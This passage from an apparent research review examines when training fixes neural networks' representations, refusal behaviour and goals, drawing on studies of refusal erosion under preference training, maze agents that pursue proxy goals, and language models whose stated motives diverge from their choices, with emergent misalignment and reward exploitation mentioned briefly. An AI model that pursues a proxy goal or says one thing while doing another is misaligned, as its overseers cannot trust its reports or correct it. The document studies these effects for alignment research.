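However, a transplanted representation did not last by itself. When the researchers dropped the additional loss at the start of fine-tuning, one recipient rose to 0.20 and then fell to 0.13, and the other reached only 0.10. Ordinary fine-tuning can evidently change a representation even when the task doesn't require it. Among the 276 models whose weights the researchers tracked, those whose weights changed most during fine-tuning tended to generalize worse. A pretrained model's potential to generalize may already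 be fixed, yet go unrealized if fine-tuning disturbs the representation it depends on.

Yang and Park repeated the transplant in Pythia language models with 160 million and 410 million weights, using invented facts about people, cities and countries. The models had to name the country a person lived in after learning the person's city and the city's country separately. In the smaller model, the worst of ten pretraining seeds scored 0.222 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.403 with a representation copied from a better seed. A control that pulled the model towards its own original representation at the same layer scored 0.256. Copying from early layers did no better than this control, and the method worked in the larger model only with a weak additional loss. These models were also small, so the role of the representation in large-scale pretraining remains unknown.

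### Refusal after further training

The earlier results on refusal support the same conclusion. Chang and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.984 between models from one pretraining run and 0.811 between models with different pretraining seeds. Reruns of one pretraining seed agreed barely more than models with different seeds, so the higher correlation within a run came mainly from sharing the trained network.

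In all these comparisons, the later training was the last stage, but developers often train a model in several stages and test it after each. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, asked whether two models that behave alike after one stage will also respond alike to the next. They made six copies of a checkpoint of OLMo-2-1B, a language model with about a billion weights, saved after 49 billion tokens of pretraining. They then trained each copy on another 500 million tokens from a different source: general web text, web text with a different filter, mathematics, synthetic educational text, discussions of norms and AI conduct, or safety text containing harmful scenarios with critiques and revisions.

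All six copies then went through the same supervised fine-tuning, which taught them to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests. Afterwards they scored within about one percentage point of each other on refusal, instruction following and general ability. The next stage was direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. It used the same general preference data for every copy and was not aimed at refusal, but it made all of them refuse less often. To measure this, Lu and colleagues defined the erosion of refusal as

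$$E = R_{\text{before}} - R_{\text{after}}$$

where $R$ is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, before and after DPO.

The copy trained on general web text lost 32.2 points on average and the copy trained on safety text lost 24.0. The safety copy did not start with a higher refusal rate, so a head start can't explain why it ended higher. A habit of repeating refusal phrases doesn't explain the result either, because the text about norms contained more explicit refusals than the safety text but gave no consistent protection.

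The same difference appeared when the researchers replaced DPO with reinforcement learning on the task of finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Refusal fell by 16.9 points in the web copy and 6.1 points in the safety copy. Both copies reached about 59% accuracy on the task, so the difference is probably not due to one copy having learned more than the other.

Matching behaviour at one stage is therefore weak evidence that two models would behave alike under untested conditions, which here meant further training. After supervised fine-tuning, the two copies' outputs matched, but their weights still held a difference from pretraining that the tests missed. Other tests might have detected it. The safety copy refused more harmless requests as well as more harmful ones, and a separate classifier found at most a weak difference in how harmful the two copies' outputs were, so "safer"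 is too specific a description of the difference.

The order of the training text also mattered. Lu and colleagues trained two further copies on the same safety text and the same filtered web text, in opposite orders. On the three sets of harmful requests, the copy that saw the safety text last lost 2.6, 25.2 and 34.8 points during DPO, compared with 12.7, 44.2 and 50.7 for the copy that saw it first. The second batch of text had largely erased the effect of the first. So a disposition learned in pretraining isn't necessarily fixed, even if it would have survived had pretraining stopped there.

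The researchers also repeated the main comparison from two later checkpoints.

| Pretraining before the fork | Size of the added text relative to earlier pretraining | Reduction in refusal loss, safety copy against web copy |
|---|---|---|
| 49 billion tokens | 1.02% | 9.1 points |
| 504 billion tokens | 0.099% | 3.0 points |
| 4 trillion tokens | 0.0125% | 0.5 points |

The first figure is slightly higher than the 8.2-point difference above because it includes test requests that overlapped with the safety text. The same 500 million tokens changed the model's response to DPO less when the fork came later. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the shrinking relative size of the added text, though it could also mean that the response was becoming fixed. They point out that using less text at the first checkpoint also weakened the effect, which almost vanished with 5 million tokens.

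That control shows that the amount of text matters, but lateness may also have its own effect. With a constant 500 million tokens, a later fork always gets less text relative to its earlier training, so the two effects can't be separated. Comparing forks at different times with the same relative amount could separate them. The nearest such pair is 50 million tokens at the first checkpoint, which had a clear effect, and 500 million at the second. But the second result varied by 4.5 points between seeds, more than its average of 3.0, so this comparison can't show whether lateness has its own effect.

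### Seeds that diverge and partly come back together

If pretraining seeds leave such lasting differences, we might expect language models from different seeds to drift steadily apart. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found a more complicated pattern. They compared five seeds at each of five sizes from *PolyPythias*, at checkpoints throughout the 143,000 steps of pretraining. For a given piece of preceding text $c$, they measured how similar the models' predictions of the next token were with

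$$\mathrm{conv}(c) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\theta,\theta'}\left[\sum_{s} p_\theta(s \mid c)\,\log\frac{p_\theta(s \mid c)}{p_{\theta'}(s \mid c)}\right]$$

where $\theta$ and $\theta'$ are two models with different seeds and $s$ runs over all possible next tokens. The value is zero if the models make identical predictions and negative otherwise.

The similarity between models went through four phases. Until about step 16, all models gave every token roughly the same probability, so they resembled each other. Between steps 16 and 256 they became much more alike, because they were all learning how common each word is and largely ignoring the context. From step 256 to about step 2,000 (roughly 0.2% to 1.4% of training), they diverged sharply as each began to use context in its own way. They then slowly became more alike again. The larger models did so faster, while the smallest finished about as far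 apart as they had started.

This pattern is a reason not to read too much into early agreement or disagreement. The models agreed strongly at step 256 because none of them had yet learned anything that could distinguish it from the others. Some of the differences at step 2,000 later disappeared, so a difference between two runs at that step may not be part of the final variation. A fork would measure how much of that final variation was already settled.

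The models could partially reconverge and still have lasting differences in how they generalize. The reconvergence is an average over text like the training data, and it was uneven across tokens. The models ended with similar predictions for common words and function words such as "the", but their predictions for rare tokens were further apart at the end than at the start. Results on unfamiliar inputs may depend on the very cases where the models did not reconverge. The exact timing may also depend partly on the learning rate, which was still rising during the first phases.

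*PolyPythias* gives a rough idea of how well a partly trained model predicts its own final behaviour. The study measured agreement on science questions with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for identical answers and 0 for chance agreement. Agreement between models trained from different seeds peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000 and settled at about 0.5 from step 10,000 onwards. Agreement between a checkpoint and the finished model of the same run was also about 0.5 at step 10,000, then rose until the end of training. So at step 10,000, which is 7% of the way through training, a model's answers predicted its own final answers no better than a finished model from another seed did.

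This doesn't prove that the final answers were still undecided at step 10,000, because the network's state might already have determined answers that the network did not yet give.

### Which studies forked, and when

These studies provide different kinds of evidence about timing, and most of them forked at one point or not at all.

| Study | Point of the fork | What differed between the copies |
|---|---|---|
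| Qin and colleagues | No fork | Separate seeds |
| Fehlauer and colleagues, *PolyPythias* | No fork | Separate seeds |
| Li and colleagues | Step 0 only | Data order |
| Chang and colleagues | End of pretraining only | Order of later training data |
| Yang and Park | Step 0 and end of pretraining, plus one fine-tuned copy from an earlier checkpoint | Data order in pretraining or fine-tuning |
| Lu and colleagues | Three points in pretraining | Content of the added text |

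Only the last two studies cover several points in training. Lu and colleagues changed the data between copies, so their forks show how far a chosen intervention can redirect a model, not how much its behaviour could still vary with ordinary training noise. Yang and Park varied only the noise, but their middle checkpoint has a single fine-tuned copy and falls at a different step in each run. None of these experiments copied pretraining runs at a series of steps, continued the copies to the end of training with new noise, and compared them on unfamiliar inputs. Frankle and colleagues ran the equivalent experiment for the basin and found that it became fixed 3% of the way through training for ResNet-20. Without such an experiment for behaviour, there is no comparable estimate of when it becomes fixed.

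### Whether fine-tuning depends on its path

The evidence does allow a partial test of a prediction about the last stage. Robert Kirk, in *Speculative inferences about path dependence in LLM supervised fine-tuning*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, argues that fine-tuning the largest language models is probably path-dependent, that is, sensitive to data order and initial weights. He describes the argument as speculative and open to experiment. It goes roughly as follows:

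1. Fine-tuned copies of BERT often end up in different basins, while copies of models with longer pretraining, such as RoBERTa, usually stay linearly connected.
2. Linearly connected models use similar mechanisms, so they generalize alike.
3. The difference arises because BERT's pretraining stopped far from convergence, the point at which further training brings little improvement.
4. The largest language models see their data only about once, so they are also far from convergence, and fine-tuning them should give varied results.

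The argument also implies that if two models have the same pretraining loss, but one is smaller and trained on more data, that one should give more consistent results when fine-tuned.

Several results described earlier weaken the argument. Copies of RoBERTa had barriers about as large as BERT's, and linearly connected networks can rely on different features. The number of passes through the data can't explain the difference between BERT and RoBERTa, because MultiBERT made about 100 passes. On some tasks, longer pretraining made MultiBERT's fine-tuning less stable, the opposite of what Kirk expected.

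His conclusion could still be right for other reasons, so direct tests are better evidence. In the models tested so far, it is mostly wrong about the noise in fine-tuning. Chang and colleagues found that copies of one pretrained model behaved almost identically even when the seeds used after pretraining differed. In Yang and Park's experiments, the fine-tuning seed made a large difference only for borderline models. The pretraining seed mattered much more in both studies.

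It is too early to dismiss the argument, because both studies varied only the order of the later training data. Fine-tuning BERT also adds a new output layer with random initial weights, and Kirk counts initial weights among the sources of path dependence. Reward models (which score a language model's answers), his other example, usually have such a layer too. He also notes that one group of developers trained a reward model with three to ten different seeds and kept the best result, which would be pointless if all seeds gave the same result.

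The second reason is that the tested models were small, and Yang and Park trained theirs for 12 passes through the pretraining data. These models may be closer to convergence than the ones Kirk had in mind, in which case consistent fine-tuning would also follow from his argument.

A better test would be to fine-tune many copies from each of several checkpoints of the same pretraining run. If he is right, the later the checkpoint, the less its copies should differ on unfamiliar inputs. In the invented world of cities, fine-tuning takes about 33,000 steps and pretraining 656,000, so fine-tuning ten copies from each of ten checkpoints would need only about as much compute as five pretraining runs.

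## Whether goals become fixed in the same way

A behavioural goal is the outcome an agent reliably pursues across situations. It is a kind of out-of-distribution behaviour, because the choices that reveal it mostly arise in situations that were rare or absent in training. This makes it harder to determine when a goal becomes fixed than when a loss basin does. Researchers can measure the barrier between any two finished networks on ordinary data, but they can identify a goal only in situations where the candidate goals call for different actions, and only if the agent is competent enough to carry them out.

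### Situations that separate two goals

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a mouse that searches a maze for cheese. In nearly all training mazes the cheese is in the top-left corner, so the mouse does equally well whether it looks for cheese or heads for the corner. The designers reward the true goal, which is reaching the cheese, while going to the corner is a proxy goal. The mouse shows goal misgeneralization if it still navigates well in new mazes but ignores cheese that lies elsewhere.

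Each maze layout is a level, $\theta$. A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions, and $V^{R}(\pi;\theta)$ is the average reward it earns in that level under the true goal $R$. $V^{\tilde R}$ is the same quantity under the proxy. A level cannot separate the two goals if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal:

$$\arg\max_{\pi} V^{\tilde R}(\pi;\theta) \subseteq \arg\max_{\pi} V^{R}(\pi;\theta)$$

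In any other level, some policy that is best for the proxy earns less than the best possible reward under the true goal. An observer needs these distinguishing levels to tell which goal the mouse has.

Training also needs distinguishing levels. Suppose total reward in a level ranges from 0 to 1 and 1% of the training levels are distinguishing. A mouse that always heads for the corner then loses at most 0.01 in average reward, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average can end with either goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version of this result. It shows that runs can learn the proxy goal but not how often they will, so training noise might decide which goal a run ends with. They also propose training agents on the levels where they fall furthest short of the best possible reward. If this worked perfectly, every run would learn to pursue the cheese, which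 would be convergence rather than commitment.

Lack of skill can look like a mixed goal. An untrained mouse that wanders at random might reach the cheese before the corner half the time, and so might a skilled mouse that sometimes prefers the cheese and sometimes the corner. An experimenter therefore has to test skill separately, for example in mazes with only one object to reach. Forking avoids part of this problem because it measures the goals of the finished children, not of the checkpoint. The children's goal may already be settled while the checkpoint is still too unskilled to have one.

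### Predictions from 2022

A 2022 post on the AI Alignment Forum, *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, suggests that if training is strongly path-dependent, finished runs may fall into a few distinct clusters instead of spreading over a continuous range. If these clusters are stable, each run enters one early and stays there. Further training reverses a slight push of the weights towards another cluster, but a strong enough push moves the run there permanently. One of the post's examples is a reinforcement-learning agent (one that learns from rewards for its actions) that ends up with the wrong proxy goal in half of its runs. If its clusters are stable, a researcher could pause training early and tell which goal the agent will have.

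The post also describes the opposite extreme, in which training keeps destroying early circuits (the parts of a network that perform particular computations) and replacing them with better ones. All runs then end up much alike, regardless of the order in which they learned things. In one of the post's diagrams, a run develops one of two mutually exclusive features, which seems permanent until a later component removes both. A safety test in the middle of such a run could find a good property that disappears just before the end. The post suggests that circuits for general intelligence might remove earlier features in this way if they form late. It is mostly neutral between the two extremes.

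A third possibility is that runs end up with different goals because of chance events late in training. Neither an early inspection nor another finished run would then predict the outcome. The post treats how well the middle of a run predicts its end and how well one run predicts another as separate questions, and leaves open how the answers are related. The settled share distinguishes the third possibility from early commitment, since it would stay near zero for most of training if late chance events determined the goal and rise early if the run committed early.

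A commenter on the post thought that some training processes are probably highly path-dependent and others are not, so one answer was unlikely to hold for most of them. The commenter noted that reinforcement-learning papers often report quite different results from different random seeds. Showing the absence of path dependence is harder, because it requires showing that two models are equivalent on practically all inputs. Another commenter offered evidence against path dependence from induction heads, attention heads that help a language model continue repeated patterns. These form suddenly, and at about the same point in training across a range of model sizes and architectures. However, models could all acquire this ability at about the same point and still differ in their goals.

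### Retraining maze agents on a second goal

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, copied trained agents and gave each copy a new goal. Their agents see an eight-by-eight maze as an image and move one cell at a time. Reaching the goal object earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode, while any other move earns a reward of −0.1. The goal objects come in three colours (black, red and blue) and four shapes (cross, diamond, plus and ring).

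The researchers trained one agent for each of the 12 combinations, using 3 million steps of PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. They then made eight copies of each agent and trained each copy for another 3 million steps, with a different red or black object as the goal. This gave 96 two-stage agents in addition to the original 12.

Brown and Young tested what the agents had come to value by putting two objects in each test maze and recording which one the agent reached first. They added a new colour and two new shapes, for a total of 24 objects and 276 pairs, and ran each agent 100 times on each pair. These 108 agents had trained in mazes that contained only one object, so training had not taught them how to choose between two.

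The agents could have chosen erratically. To test this, the researchers gave each object a score $s$ for each agent, much like a chess rating, and assumed that the probability of choosing $A$ over $B$ depends only on the difference:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

The scores were fitted to three-quarters of the pairs. They correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often for 89.73% of the remaining pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. A single ranking therefore describes most of an agent's choices, which is good evidence that the agents have something like goals in the behavioural sense.

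Agents tended to pursue objects that shared features with their training goal, and shape usually mattered more than colour. Of the features, the cross influenced later choices most and black least. The preferences that agents learned in the first stage persisted after the second, even for features the second goal lacked. When the two goals shared a feature, agents valued that feature more than if it had appeared only in the second stage, and they valued the new goal's other feature less. Reversing the order of two goals that shared a feature could change the final preferences significantly.

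### How earlier values can persist

Brown and Young explain these effects with a model in which training adjusts a small set of feature values, $w$. An object's total value is the sum of the values of its features, and training on an object raises this total until it reaches a target $v^*$. If we treat all features as equally easy to learn and unrelated to each other, the update is

$$w' = w + \frac{v^* - \phi\cdot w}{\|\phi\|^2}\,\phi$$

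where $\phi$ has a 1 for each feature of the goal and 0 elsewhere. Since each object has one colour and one shape, training divides any shortfall equally between them. With a target of 1 and starting values of 0, the results are:

| Training | Value of red | Value of black | Value of cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Black cross only | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Red cross, then black cross | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
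| Black cross, then red cross | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

In the third row, the agent already values crosses when the second stage begins, so the black cross starts with half its target value and black gains only 0.25. Red keeps its full value because the second stage has no red objects and so never penalizes the agent for preferring them. This simplified agent ends up valuing the red cross at 1.25 and the black cross at 1, so it slightly prefers the goal it learned first.

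In the full model, some features can also be easier to learn than others, and training on one feature can change the value of another. Brown and Young fitted it to 298 agents, including some whose training mazes also contained a distractor object. When they fitted the model only to agents with one training stage, it predicted the preferences of agents with two. A version that used only the latest goal did clearly worse.

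A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well as the full model. If the first goal became fixed, swapping the two goals should usually change the result greatly, and a model that ignores order should fail. Its success suggests that both stages contribute and neither dominates. The experiment therefore shows that early goals have lasting effects, but not that the first goal an agent learns becomes permanent.

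The design also cannot show when training noise stops affecting the goal. It forks agents only between stages, and the copies differ in what earns reward. Brown and Young trained each agent with a single seed, so they never gave two copies of the same parent the same second goal but different noise. They argue that the many combinations of goals partly make up for this, because the same patterns recur across similar agents. Those patterns help to establish the average effects of goals, but they do not show how much two copies with the same rewards would differ.

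### When an early preference reinforces itself

In reinforcement learning, an agent's choices affect what it learns from next, so a small early preference could reinforce itself. *Self-Confirming Superposition Traps in Reinforcement Learning* studies an agent that chooses between two branches and then performs a task, where its accuracy affects its reward. The agent's network has too few internal dimensions to represent every input feature separately, so some features interfere with each other. Training reduces the interference that affects performance on the branch the agent usually takes. The agent therefore remains bad at the other branch and has a reason to keep avoiding it, even if that branch would give more reward after enough training.

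In the simplified model, the probability $p$ of taking the potentially better branch changes at the rate

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = p(1-p)\big[\delta - D(p)\big]$$

where $\delta$ is that branch's built-in reward advantage and $D(p)$ is how much worse the agent performs on it once the network has adapted to $p$. When $\delta = 0.5$, the two terms balance at $p \approx 0.436$. An agent that starts below this value eventually abandons the better branch, and one that starts above it eventually always takes it. If someone nudges an agent from 0.40 to 0.43, the change fades, but a nudge from 0.40 to 0.45 reverses the outcome. This is the all-or-nothing response that the 2022 post describes.

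Neural networks trained with PPO on a similar two-step task behaved in much the same way. The researchers started 100 narrow networks with a low probability of choosing the better branch and 100 with a high one. Only four of the low-start networks ended up favouring the better branch, compared with all 100 of the high-start networks. Across all 200 runs, the starting preference accounts for about 92% of the variance in which branch the network ended up favouring, so most of the outcome was settled before training began. This share is high partly because the researchers chose such different starting preferences. Wide networks all ended up favouring the better branch regardless of how they started.

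The experiment described earlier, in which the outcome depended on the network's width and not on its starting preference, used a longer, four-stage task. Narrow networks finished it with an average return of about 0.61. With the same algorithm, the outcome depended strongly on the starting point in one task and not at all in another, which supports the commenter's view that path dependence varies between training processes.

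The researchers also ran matched forks on the four-stage task. They first trained 20 narrow networks with extra practice on the better branch, then copied each network along with its optimizer, simulator and random-number generators. One copy always began its episodes at the first stage. The other began at any of the four stages for about 4.2 million steps, then only at the first stage for another 4.2 million. In all 20 pairs, the copy that had practised at every stage finished with a higher return, and this was also true when the researchers froze the part of the network that encodes the input.

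Much of the benefit came from preventing a decline. The networks' average error on the better branch was 0.323 at the fork. It rose to 0.610 in copies that always began at the first stage and fell to 0.219 in the others. A temporary change in training can therefore affect networks well after ordinary training resumes. However, the copies differed in their starting stages, not just in noise, so the experiment doesn't measure how settled the outcome was.

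Intervening later did not help. The researchers took a narrow network that had already trained the ordinary way for about 8.4 million steps and gave copies of it extra practice on the better branch. In two sets of five runs, controls included, every run finished with a return between 0.61 and 0.64, about the same as ordinary training. This is what we would expect if the network commits early, but the evidence is weak because it comes from a single seed, and both the intervention and the network's earlier training differed from those in the successful forks.

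These agents' choices also don't show that they had different goals. All of them received reward for the same things, and an agent that avoided the better branch did so because it performed badly there. Someone who saw only its choices might conclude that it preferred the other outcome, so an experimenter needs to check that the agent can reach both outcomes before treating its choice as evidence of a goal.

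### Language models with two possible motives

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) studied competing motives in language models in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*. Midtraining continues pretraining on selected documents before the model learns to act as an assistant. The researchers invented a world where the model chooses a ship for each trading run. They midtrained some models on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of rules, and others on documents about dispatchers who maximize profit. The main experiments used 190 million tokens of midtraining and GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion weights.

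After teaching the models to follow instructions, the researchers fine-tuned them on 8,192 ship choices. In the ambiguous version, the charter and profit always favoured the same ship. In another version, 164 of the examples (2%) favoured the motive the model had not read about in midtraining. The researchers then tested the models on choices where the two motives conflicted.

| Midtraining documents | Choice measured | After ambiguous fine-tuning | With 2% conflicting examples |
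|---|---|---|---|
| Charter-following dispatchers | Follows the charter | 90% | 13% |
| Profit-maximizing dispatchers | Maximizes profit | 92% | 46% |

Each row compares two continuations of one midtrained model, so it amounts to a fork in which the data differ. After ambiguous fine-tuning, the models' choices depended almost entirely on their midtraining. But a small number of conflicting examples was enough to change the motive, so this dependence doesn't show that the motive was fixed before fine-tuning began.

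This resembles the mouse whose training rarely separates the cheese from the corner. The theorem about the mouse shows that training can reach a high score without being affected by the rare levels that do separate them. In these language models, however, distinguishing examples that made up 2% of the fine-tuning data were enough to shift most of the charter-trained model's choices.

The response was also a matter of degree. The profit-trained model ended up choosing profit about half the time. When the researchers raised the price of the ship that the charter required, the charter-trained model that was also trained on conflicting examples followed the charter less and less often, while the one trained without them hardly changed. But these results don't directly test the 2022 prediction, because the conflicting examples were in the fine-tuning data throughout. A direct test would be to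 remove them partway through and check whether the original motive returned.

The models' statements about their motives poorly predicted their choices. In ordinary conversation, the two charter-trained models discussed and endorsed the charter at similar rates, although one followed it in 90% of the conflicts and the other in 13%. Any experiment that tries to find when a goal becomes fixed therefore needs to measure choices as well as statements.

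The method of fine-tuning also mattered. In Gemma-4-26B-A4B, supervised fine-tuning on ambiguous examples left charter-following 34% higher in the charter-trained model than in a control. With reinforcement learning and no reasoning before answering, the difference was only 8%. Versions that did reason first sometimes quoted the charter word for word but then chose profit. A motive that seems fixed under one kind of later training may be much less fixed under another.

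Brown and Young cite other cases in which later training data changed a language model's behaviour unexpectedly. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning on a narrow task makes a model behave badly in many unrelated situations, and training a model to exploit flaws in its reward can have a similar effect. To find out when chance stops affecting a model's behaviour, researchers would instead need to give several copies the same data and vary only the noise, as in the refusal experiments described earlier.

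### An experiment that would date a goal

Brown and Young's mazes would suit such an experiment. An agent trained to reach red crosses could learn to pursue either red objects or crosses, and a test maze with a black cross and a red ring would show which. However, because shape usually matters more than colour, nearly all agents might learn to pursue crosses. The experimenter would first need to find a combination of shape and colour for which agents trained from different seeds learn different goals. If no combination worked, adding a few training mazes that reward one of the two goals might produce this difference.

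The next step would be the 219-run design described earlier, with 50 parents from different seeds and one extra child at each of five forks. It would take about twice as much training as the 108 stages used in Brown and Young's analysis of preferences. Each child would also need its parent's current maze, then continue with new random mazes, sampled actions and batches. Both objects should be equally easy to reach in the test mazes, and mazes with a single object would show whether the agent can reach each one. Testing each checkpoint's own preferences would show whether the final goal is visible by the time it is settled.

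In a second part of the experiment, one copy at each fork would train briefly in mazes that reward the other goal and then return to ordinary training. Varying the length of this interruption would show whether its effect grows gradually or appears suddenly past a threshold. Two copies of an image classifier receive the same training if they are given the same random numbers, but two agents would not, because agents that act differently have different experiences. The experimenter would therefore need several copies with the interruption and several without it.

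The possible explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Goals of runs from different seeds | Children of an early fork | Effect of a brief early intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early commitment | A few distinct clusters | Usually share their parent's goal | Fades if weak, permanent if strong |
| Later circuits replace early ones | Nearly all the same | Agree, but so do children of different parents | Fades |
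| Late chance events decide | Different goals | Agree no more often than unrelated runs | Fades |
| Values accumulate throughout training | A continuous range | Resemble their parent slightly, and more so for later forks | Leaves a trace that grows with its strength |

The last row extends Brown and Young's model of feature values from separate stages to a single run. In the extended model, the goal doesn't become fixed at any particular moment, so the settled share should rise gradually.

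A similar experiment could use the ship-choosing language models. The experimenter would mix charter and profit documents during midtraining until models fine-tuned on ambiguous examples ended up with different motives, then fork the training runs at several points in midtraining and fine-tuning. Forks during fine-tuning would take fairly little compute, since each copy would need at most a few thousand examples.

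In either version, the experimenter could also measure the barrier between the finished children of each fork, which would show when the basin became fixed in the same runs used to find when the goal did. If children from forks at 10% of training shared a basin but still pursued different goals, the basin would have become fixed first, and we could infer little from its timing about when the goal did. If the two times matched across several tasks, the barrier might be an early sign that a goal had become fixed, even if no one knew in advance which situations would reveal that goal.
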